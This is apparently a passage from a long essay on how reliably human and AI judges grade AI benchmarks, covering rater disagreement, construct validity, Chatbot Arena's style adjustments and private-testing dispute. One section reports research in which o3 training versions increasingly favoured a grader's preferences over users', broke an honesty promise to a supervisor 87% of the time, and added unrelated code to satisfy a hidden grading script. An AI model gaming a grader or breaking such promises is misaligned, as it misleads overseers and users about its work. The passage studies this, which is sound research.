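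Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades, given by 186 physicians. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion, and 94% had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would have disagreed in about 35% of cases by chance, which makes kappa about 0.36. That is only slightly higher than the NeurIPS committees' kappa, even though the physicians answered a yes-or-no question about a single criterion.

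Borgohain and Mariathas report that the original HealthBench paper put agreement between physicians lower, at 55% to 75%. That range probably comes from a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally, since the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on such a measure across medical themes.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for causes of the physicians' disagreement, mostly without success. The criterion being applied explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and the medical specialty explained almost none. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where medicine itself has no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

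So a benchmark's makers may be able to reduce disagreement by telling judges more about the situation. A maintainer who doesn't know whether the calendar must run on old phones has to guess, and a colleague may guess differently. The improvement would probably be modest, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What another judge buys

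If one verdict is unreliable, the makers can average several. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for the effect in 1910. If *R* is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

*R_k* = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

Reliability here means the expected correlation between one panel's scores and those of another panel of the same size. For yes-or-no verdicts by equally strict judges, kappa approximates *R* well. The table applies the formula to the two kappa values from the 200 patches.

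| Judges | One judge's reliability is 0.42 | One judge's reliability is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 27 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

In the first column, going from one judge to three adds 0.26, while going from nine to 27 adds only 0.08 at a much higher cost. Nine judges in the second column are barely better than one in the first.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. The NeurIPS data suggest that when they are not, averaging scores improves agreement less than the formula predicts. Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, an offset for reviewers who are generally strict or lenient, and a remainder, with variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for the offset, the scores of two single reviewers should therefore have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28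 + 1.27), or 0.50. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three, but the correlation between the two committees' averages was only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

Cortes and Lawrence regard 0.55 as consistent with their model, but they compare it with the 0.50 for single reviewers. Their simulation of three-person committees also looks optimistic. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 62% of the papers the first accepted, but both experiments found about half. They mention sampling error and the simplicity of the simulation as possible reasons. Another possible reason is that committee members discuss the papers, so one reviewer's mistake can spread to the others. Agreement within a panel then overstates how well a different panel would agree with it. Benchmark makers can limit this by recording each judge's verdict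 before any discussion.

### When the same judges grade every task

Reliability for a single patch is only part of the problem, because benchmarks publish averages over many tasks. Suppose each of *k* judges grades an agent's work on all *n* tasks. The variance of the average score is then

σ²_task / *n* + σ²_judge / *k* + σ²_residual / (*nk*).

The task part arises because another sample of tasks might have been easier or harder. The judge part comes from differences in how strict the judges are across all tasks. The residual is everything else, such as a judge's mood that day or her reaction to one patch.

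For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that differences in physicians' leniency account for a variance of 0.0043 (2.4% of the total) and differences between criteria for 0.0286. The residual is 0.1477, but their model has no term for the individual case, so this figure includes both physicians' disagreement and real differences in the quality of replies.

A rough calculation can split the residual variance between disagreement among physicians and differences between cases. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance among graders of the same case is half the rate of disagreement, or 0.11. Subtracting 0.0043 for leniency leaves 0.106 for other disagreement. The remaining 0.042 of the residual comes from differences between cases. Adding the 0.0286 for the criteria gives a task part of about 0.071.

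The next table uses these values to show the typical error of an average score, in percentage points. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so it is less than the errors added together.

| Cases | Physicians who grade them all | Error from cases | Error from leniency | Residual error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
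| 10,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

With three physicians, grading a hundred times as many cases reduces the total error only from 5.0 points to 3.8. Differences in leniency, which looked negligible in single grades, then account for nearly all the error in the average, because adding cases reduces the error from every other source but not from leniency. HealthBench is much less exposed to this problem because it spread the work over 186 physicians.

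Leniency matters most when different panels grade different agents. If the same three maintainers grade agents A and B, a generous maintainer raises both scores, and the gap between the scores stays about the same. A preference for one agent's style does change the gap. Suppose maintainers vary in how much they favour A's style over B's, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average preference of three maintainers will typically differ from the average across all maintainers by 6 / √3, or about 3.5 points, whether they grade 100 tasks or 10,000. Only adding graders would reduce this error, and they would have to come from outside the project if everyone inside it shares the preference.

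### More tasks or more raters?

Most benchmarks can collect only a limited number of grades. For an average score, the formula suggests grading as many tasks as possible once each, provided that enough different judges share the work. If the total number of grades, *nk*, is fixed, the residual part is fixed too, while the task part shrinks with every added task. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings based on human ratings of documents were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many.

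Google researchers Korn and Welty have since argued in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that one to five raters per item are often too few. They compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to judging a restaurant, where 1,000 people can each try one meal or 20 people can all try the same 50. They recommend more items for measuring how often a model matches the majority's answer, and more raters per item, often over ten, for measuring how well it reflects the whole range of opinion.

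This advice comes from simulations that Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model to several sets of real ratings and used it to generate answers for a crowd of people and two imaginary AI models. Model A gave each answer as often as people did, while model B's answers had 30% random noise mixed in. Because A was better by design, they could look for the fewest ratings a statistical test needed to show it, and the best way to divide them.

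| What people rated | Matching the majority: total ratings | Raters per item | Matching the spread of opinion: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Total variation, the measure of spread, compares how often people and the model give each answer. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a model that does so 60% of the time scores better than one that always calls it toxic. One rating per item is not enough to estimate these proportions, so the measure needs many raters.

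At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight items. That may be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but eight tasks would be a poor sample of what a maintainer wants from an agent. The small totals also depend on the large difference between the two models. Pandita and Homan (2026) report in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* that, in an earlier simulation with smaller differences, comparing average errors on 1,000 items took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

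These simulations also treated every rating as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. In the data on toxic comments, the same group of people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the new simulation kept those groups together, the number of ratings needed to compare models rose from 500 to 2,500 for majority answers and to 1,000 for some other measures. The increase comes from the judge part of the error, and a benchmark that ignores it will report margins that are too narrow.

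Nobody has yet tested these recommendations by collecting new ratings that follow them. The existing data come mainly from quick judgements by members of the public, and 1,000 ratings from experts such as GDPval's would cost far more.

### Mistakes or different standards?

All these calculations measure how large disagreement is, but they don't show its cause. Each piece of work may deserve a particular grade that judges miss by varying amounts, or judges may apply different standards, so that two who disagree can each be right by their own standard.

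If experts disagree because some of them have made mistakes, the test's makers should average the grades or take a majority vote, and publish the score with a margin of error. Adding judges will bring the result closer to the right answer, as long as their errors are independent and each judge is right more often than not. When experts disagree because their standards differ, Pandita and Homan object to majority voting because it hides minority perspectives, and they favour keeping each person's answer.

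The choice can change a score considerably. Suppose 60% of maintainers prefer agent A's brief reports on every task and 40% prefer agent B's detailed ones. If a new random panel votes on each task, A wins 60% of tasks with one judge, 65% with three and 73% with nine. If all the maintainers vote, A wins every task. If the disagreement comes from judges' errors, a larger panel improves the score because its majority is more likely to be right. If the maintainers want different things, a larger panel raises A's score even though nobody's opinion of A has changed.

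Averaging the individual votes would leave A at 60% whatever the panel's size, but the average, like a Bradley–Terry score, would hide the two camps. Publishing each judge's results would show them.

Asking the same judge twice is a good way to tell error from a difference in standards. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. In other research, pathologists' agreement on such cases was 48%. Since pathologists contradicted themselves almost as often, different standards can't explain most of the disagreement. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody can make this comparison there.

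If a judge is consistent, researchers can look for a pattern in her decisions across tasks. For example, one maintainer may reject every patch with duplicated logic while another never does. That would suggest that their standards differ, but the strict maintainer could also be making a consistent mistake, such as wrongly believing that the duplicate slows the program down. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking for her reasons and, if she cites speed, timing the program.

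Researchers can also show each judge the other's objections. The NeurIPS organisers did something similar in 2021 by sending the senior researchers on each committee the other committee's reviews of disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the researchers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had missed an incorrect proof or earlier work that the other had found, which is plainly an error. The 45% is harder to interpret, since people may defend a decision out of pride as well as principle. Beygelzimer and colleagues also received responses for only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and from both committees for only 18.

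Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in corrected review scores to "subjective opinion". Their model can't establish this, because that half includes everything that reviewers of the same paper don't share. A reviewer who overlooks a mistake in a proof adds to it just as much as one who finds the topic dull.

The HealthBench result on missing information doesn't fit either reading well. Two physicians who imagine different patients may each grade correctly for the patient they have in mind. Averaging their grades would hide the problem, and publishing both would suggest a conflict of standards that may not exist. It would be better to describe the patient more fully and ask the physicians to grade again.

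A benchmark doesn't have to treat every disagreement between judges the same way. For the calendar patch, the benchmark's makers could combine the judges' verdicts on whether the program still crashes, and publish the spread of opinion on whether the report is too long.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Judges can agree closely without measuring what the benchmark claims to measure. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based only on how many references they contain, and so would agree perfectly while choosing badly.

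To check validity, researchers need evidence from outside the panel. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 review scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. However, citations measure quality imperfectly, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect.

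They also argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, some inconsistency may be preferable, because consistent mistakes always fall on the same kind of paper. In software, a panel that unanimously disliked an agent's sound but unusual style would reject all of its patches, while a divided panel might accept some.

Benchmark makers can raise agreement among experts in ways that make a score less valid. The HealthBench physicians agreed most about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad. A software benchmark could raise agreement by dropping every task on which maintainers disagreed. If it were presented as a measure of what maintainers accept, it would then leave out many of the close decisions they make in practice.

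## When is a preference part of what is measured, and when is it a bias?

Judges can all agree that a report looks unprofessional without settling whether its appearance should affect the score. Suppose a baker asks two agents whether she can afford a second shop. Agent A's figures are right, but its PDF has a chart that runs off the page and black squares where some characters should be. Agent B's report looks good but overstates the yearly profit by 5%. A panel of accountants prefers B's report because A's would embarrass them in front of a client.

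The accountants' preference for a tidy document belongs in the score if the test is meant to measure whether a client would accept the work, but it is a bias if the test is meant to measure whether the analysis is correct, because it ranks the less accurate agent first.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. It can leave out something that belongs, which he called construct under-representation, or its scores can vary because of something that doesn't belong, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics exam made up of long word problems has construct-irrelevant variance if slow readers lose marks for their reading. So does a benchmark of correct analysis that deducts marks for ugly charts. A benchmark of client-ready work that checks only the figures under-represents its construct.

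Some formatting faults count under both constructs. If a black square replaces a minus sign, the baker may read a loss as a profit, and the analysis that reaches her is wrong. A grader therefore has to consider how a fault affects the reader, since "formatting" covers both a dull typeface and a missing minus sign.

Under this account, benchmark makers can count any bias as part of what is measured by defining the construct as "whatever our panel likes". The score is then valid only as a measure of what the panel likes, which interests few people, and the company can no longer advertise it as evidence that its agent is the best analyst.

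### Layout and accuracy in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval asked professionals to compare whole documents, and Patwardhan and colleagues say the graders often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate for every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions.

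A client who wants a finished slide deck can rely on the overall ranking, which put Claude first. A client who will copy the figures into her own template might reasonably choose GPT-5 instead.

However, the differences between file types don't isolate the effect of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. The models also had different tools. OpenAI ran Claude through Claude's user interface to use a new file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. Some of Claude's advantage in PDFs and spreadsheets may come from the software around the model.

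A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of appearance. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares. OpenAI wrote general instructions telling the model to turn its documents into images, inspect them and correct any faults. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have other causes, because the instructions also told the model to check its work for correctness and avoid padding, and OpenAI improved the harness as well. But a fault that a page of instructions can largely remove is weak evidence about a model's analytical ability, even though it is a nuisance to whoever opens the file.

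The graders could also sometimes guess which model had written a document. If they recognised a model in 30% of comparisons, and recognition raised its chance of winning those by 10 percentage points, its overall win rate would rise by 3 percentage points. This would be a bias under either construct, since neither includes brand loyalty.

### Rules, numbers and the trained eye

Scientists have long wanted tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. *Objectivity* (2007), by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, traces this wish through the atlases that scientists made to show one another what to look for. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he saw that they were irregular and that he had been correcting them in his drawings. Daston and Galison call the ideal that developed in response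 "mechanical objectivity". Under this ideal, a procedure makes the record so that the observer's expectations don't affect it. In the twentieth century, many scientists found this too restrictive. The makers of atlases of brain waves and X-rays asked readers to develop a trained eye, because no simple rule separated a normal trace from a diseased one.

An automatic check follows the ideal of reproducible measurement, and a maintainer's review follows the ideal of expert judgement. Once written, the check can't favour a familiar style, but the maintainer can notice a fault that nobody thought to write a check for.

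*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, helps explain why institutions often choose the rule anyway. Porter argues that officials turn to strict calculation when outsiders don't trust their discretion. US Army engineers developed cost–benefit analysis while facing powerful opponents of their dams and canals. Nineteenth-century British actuaries, who had more authority, told Parliament that no formula could replace their judgement. AI companies are closer to the engineers' position when they publish scores for customers and competitors who suspect them of favouritism. A test that anyone can rerun addresses that suspicion, but doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing.

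Values also affect the choice of a benchmark's pass mark. The philosopher Heather Douglas, reviving an argument Richard Rudner made in the 1950s, holds that how much evidence we should demand for a claim depends partly on the harm of being wrong. If merging a faulty patch into the calendar program does as much harm as rejecting a good one, a maintainer should merge whenever the patch is more likely good than bad. If the same code schedules hospital treatment, and merging a faulty patch does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, she should merge only when she is at least 90% sure the patch is good. Two maintainers who agree on the facts and the chance of a fault can therefore still set different pass marks if they weigh the harms differently.

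### Can a score with values in it be objective?

A preference in a criterion helps define what the evidence is about, whereas a threshold only sets how much evidence is enough. *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (Alexandrova, 2018) calls an empirical claim "mixed" if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and a value judgement helps define at least one of the variables. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because researchers must first decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or functioning well. "More reasoning time improves an agent's reports" is also mixed if "improves" includes how pleasant the reports are to read.

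*Values in science* (Peters, 2020) explains two dangers of such claims, which Alexandrova calls inattention and imposition. Inattention occurs when researchers fail to notice their own value judgements and so lend them the authority of science. A benchmark that publishes one percentage for "code quality" runs this risk. Imposition occurs when researchers build in a standard that the people concerned have good reason to reject, which is a risk for a benchmark that applies a single project's house style to everybody.

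Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science under three rules: make the value assumptions explicit, check whether the result holds despite disagreement about them, and consult the relevant parties. She writes in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* on The Brains Blog that the field's legitimacy doesn't depend on finding the true theory of well-being.

Benchmark makers can often apply the second rule with simple arithmetic. In LH-Bench, Claude Code stayed ahead of Codex under almost any plausible weights, so people with quite different priorities could accept the ranking. When one agent is better on correctness and the other on style, maintainers who disagree about the weights may not be able to agree on a ranking, even after discussing it openly.

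The best objection to Alexandrova is that stating the values makes a special kind of objectivity unnecessary. It starts from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's distinction between appraising, which means endorsing an ideal, and estimating, which means judging how far something has the features the ideal requires. Writing a rubric involves appraisal, and grading a patch against it is estimation. So the benchmark can report that if good work means meeting these criteria with these weights, agent A does better work than agent B. A maintainer who rejects the criteria can accept that conditional claim, because it doesn't require her to share them.

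Alexandrova replies that this only moves the value judgement to the choice of definition, and wastes what researchers learn about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists came to think attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they had seen what orphanages do to children. Similarly, a maintainer may have learned to dislike duplicated logic by repairing it. Peters answers that whoever chooses the definition can and should ask the people who have this knowledge.

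Peters seems right that a conditional claim with a clear definition is objective in the ordinary sense. In practice, however, readers lose sight of the condition when they see one agent ranked above another on a leaderboard. The definition also influences what developers build next. Alexandrova's rules are therefore still useful for choosing a definition and labelling the score, even if the score needs no new theory of objectivity. The rules require that outsiders can see enough of a benchmark to object, which is difficult when its tasks are private, as FrontierCode's are.

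### Adjusting votes for style

These ideas are harder to apply to public voting, because nobody tells the voters what to value. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a request, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its operators (first LMSYS, then LMArena, now Arena) use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt to separate style from substance. The researchers added terms for style to the model, so that the log-odds of answer *i* beating answer *j* became

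ln(P / (1 − P)) = *a_i* − *a_j* + γ*z*.

Here *z* is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature. The researchers estimated γ from the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. They divided each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, then put the result on a standard scale. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) therefore count as nearly equal in length, with a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a ratio of 0.33.

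Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two otherwise equal answers differed in length by one unit on the standard scale, the longer one would win about 56% of votes under the formula. The same difference in lists would give 51%. Such small advantages can move a model many places in the ranking when many competitors have similar scores. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

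The adjusted ranking estimates which model voters would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. This is closer to a ranking by substance, but a longer answer may win because it contains something useful, as with the lawyers' memos in JudgmentBench, and the adjustment can remove credit for that too. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says that what counts as a confounder (an outside influence that distorts a comparison) is partly a matter of interpretation. In Messick's terms, adjusting for length removes some irrelevant variance at the risk of under-representing thoroughness.

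Readers can also put style above facts. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave members of the public, experts and language models answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. This preference is hard to defend if accuracy is part of what is being measured. Wu and Aji proposed rating accuracy and other qualities separately, which improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the public's.

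Arena's operators have since extended the style adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they dropped the adjustment from the search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently. In May 2026 they found two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, in which a user's ordinary chat turns into a contest between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

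The side of the screen on which an answer appears is not part of any plausible construct, so correcting for it is easy to justify. The second effect is more debatable, since a user in mid-conversation may value an answer that continues in the same manner. Speed is debatable for the same reason. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. This adjustment makes sense for comparing the quality of answers, but people who have to wait for those answers may want slowness to count against a model.

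### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a different complaint about Arena. It found that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish only one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models there.

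Choosing the best score among several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model in Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, and the numbers support that reply. Each score had a 95% margin of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four.

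The same figures give a rough idea of how much luck could add. The higher-scoring of two equally good entries has an expected advantage of 0.56 standard errors, or 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 has about 2 standard errors, or 21 points. More votes would shrink both advantages. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but gave the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

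Arena's argument is convincing about luck, but it doesn't apply to real differences between versions. If the true popularity of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the most popular will be about 40 points above the average, and it will keep its lead as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

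Arena regards that kind of gain as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. LMArena has also written that it is good when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Whether this is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to show which available model voters like most, a company that finds and releases its most popular version deserves its rank. But many people read the ranking as a measure of general ability, and for that purpose a version chosen for its popularity on one website has an unfair advantage over models chosen for other qualities.

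Meta's entry on Arena made the problem visible. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" Llama 4 model was customised for human preference. They added the publicly available version to the site and changed their rules. Willison, a software developer with no model on Arena, later complained that Arena's first answer to Singh and colleagues did not address the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and hide the lower scores.

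The two sides also disagreed about training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model newly trained on Arena data. The experiment still shows that training on one audience's requests can raise a score without improving the model much elsewhere.

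Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. In its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published in May, LMArena promised a public list of retired models. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the policy also marked the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025 the mark, now called "preliminary", has applied to any model that its maker first tested anonymously. But the rules of Arena (2026) still allow companies to test several versions in private, and the site doesn't publish the scores of versions they never release. Singh and colleagues had asked for both a limit, such as three versions at a time, and publication of every score. In the 2025 policy, LMArena also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard. The April 2026 version says the company releases "a fraction" of its data, which it considers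 enough for an audit.

In June 2026 the company also opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard that uses votes along with signs such as file downloads and repeated attempts. The company still had to choose what to measure. One score, for how well an agent responds to correction, at first counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Agents therefore got no credit for avoiding mistakes, and making more of them gave an agent more chances to succeed. The score under-represented what it was meant to measure, a fault unrelated to anyone's taste. Arena changed the formula in September.

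### Who picks the judges and the criteria?

A preference that is part of what is measured can still bias the score if the panel holds it more often than the intended users do. Suppose accountants at large firms prefer agent A's reports in 60% of comparisons, and accountants at small firms prefer them in 40%. A panel with 80% of its members from large firms and the rest from small ones gives A a win rate of 56%. If 70% of the intended users work at small firms and the rest at large ones, A's win rate among users is 46%, so A should have lost. Adding more accountants in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

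GDPval's tasks came from professionals whom OpenAI chose for their record of recognition, promotion and management, and then required to complete an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Apple and Boeing. They are good judges of what succeeds in large organisations, but may know less about what a baker needs. The graders were also professionals, so no clients were asked to judge the work.

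Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, offers a general formula. If group *h* gives criterion *k* the weight *w_hk*, and the group itself has importance *a_h*, the criterion's final weight is

*w_k* = Σ *a_h w_hk* / Σ *a_h*.

An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the benchmark's developers have all the importance. The formula makes that choice explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much a maintainer's wishes should count compared with a user's. Waggoner's paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on a real benchmark.

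The choice is more delicate when a company writes the criteria and also sells a product they could be used to score. OpenAI is in this position with GDPval, and Cognition is with FrontierCode and its agent Devin. Such a company can gain without cheating, because its staff know their own product's habits and may sincerely regard them as good practice. If they try ten defensible sets of weights and publish the one under which their agent does best, they get the same kind of advantage as a company that enters ten versions on Arena.

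OpenAI published a GDPval result that ranked a competitor's model first, which is evidence against assuming that a company will choose criteria that favour its own models. One such result can't show that the criteria are neutral, because the competitor might have led by more under different criteria. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks that arise when evaluators hide some or all of their methods, including the risk that models may adapt to the formats and subjects popular on a particular leaderboard. A company can reduce suspicion by fixing its criteria before it runs any model and publishing the results for each criterion.

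### When developers train towards the grader

In the cases so far, the grader's preferences have not shaped the agents' behaviour. They do in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do good work or to figure out what the grader likes. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good work.

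In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows a grader's preference to earn reward or because it believes users share that preference. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

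If *R*₁ is the share of programs with list comprehensions when the grader favours them, and *R*₂ is the share when users favour them, the measure is

Δ = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)).

With shares of 70% and 30%, Δ is about 1.7. A positive value means the model's choices favour the grader, and a negative value means they favour users. The researchers also tested two other neutral choices, single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors, and compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership as well as with users. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time.

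They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

The same thing happened with a more important choice than quotation marks. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so only the belief that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour.

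The researchers tested training versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released, and used mainly programming tasks. They also can't rule out that something in the invented documents favoured one side. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can make a model more sensitive to a grader's preferences, but weaker evidence about how often commercial agents behave this way.

When agents are trained to satisfy a preference, it can change from a useful signal in a benchmark into a bias. Suppose an agent has never trained on maintainers' rubrics and uses a calendar project's existing date function without being told to. It has probably read the surrounding code carefully, so it is likely to do well in other projects. An agent whose training rewarded that habit may do the same thing without reading anything else. Both agents get the same score on this criterion, but the second agent's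 score doesn't predict much about its other work. A small amount of training data that reflects a preference may be enough to cause this problem. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% of biased data can give a model trained on preferences a significant bias towards particular formats.

Automatic checks don't prevent this. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model added unrelated code to its program because a hidden grading script checked for it.

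### Three tests for a suspect preference

Benchmark makers can test whether a feature distorts their scores by changing only that feature. For GDPval, OpenAI could produce each report twice, once with clean formatting and once with the chart cut off, and ask different graders to compare each version with the human professional's work. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would come from the layout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, OpenAI would need about 1,600 independent comparisons of each version, each taking more than an hour. Having each grader see clean versions of some reports and cut-off versions of others would reduce that number. Length is harder to isolate than layout, as JudgmentBench found, because expanding an answer usually changes its content.

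This test measures how much a feature matters to the graders, but not whether it should matter. Replacing the panel gives some evidence about whether it should. If bakers rank the agents in the same order as accountants do, the benchmark's makers have less reason to worry that the order reflects the habits of one profession. If the order changes, they should check which group's preferences the score is meant to represent. The new panel has to differ in background, since a second group of accountants from the same firms would probably share the first group's tastes. If an agent was trained on one panel's verdicts, a panel that played no part in the training is especially informative.

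The makers can also show the intended users how the criterion changes the results, then ask whether they endorse it. Someone who always votes for the longer answer may say, once she learns this, that she doesn't want length to count. The baker might say she would accept an ugly chart to get the right profit figure, but not a report she can't show to her bank. Her answer shouldn't always be final, because an accountant may know that a dull-looking note about tax will save her from a fine. The accountant can then explain this and ask again. If she understands the reason and still doesn't care about the criterion, it doesn't belong in a score meant to measure what is useful to her.

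## Can an AI grader make expert judgement reproducible?

Experts are too slow to grade every new agent. Grading one model on GDPval takes them about 2,000 hours, and anyone repeating the test has to recruit them again. AI graders are far cheaper. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three language models each grade agents' 1,602 attempts at scientific work. The 4,806 assessments cost $997, or about 21 cents each.

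An AI grader receives the task, the agent's work, and either a rubric or a second piece of work for comparison. It returns a verdict, such as a pass or fail on each criterion, a mark out of ten, or a choice between the two pieces, usually with a short reason. Some graders are agents themselves. The graders in K-Bench could run commands and open the files each agent had produced, and they opened four files per assessment on average.

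Repeatability is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same work again, and fidelity is how often its verdict matches the experts'. If a grader accepts the same bad patch every time, the benchmark's score is reproducible but doesn't reliably measure expert judgement.

### Getting the same verdict twice
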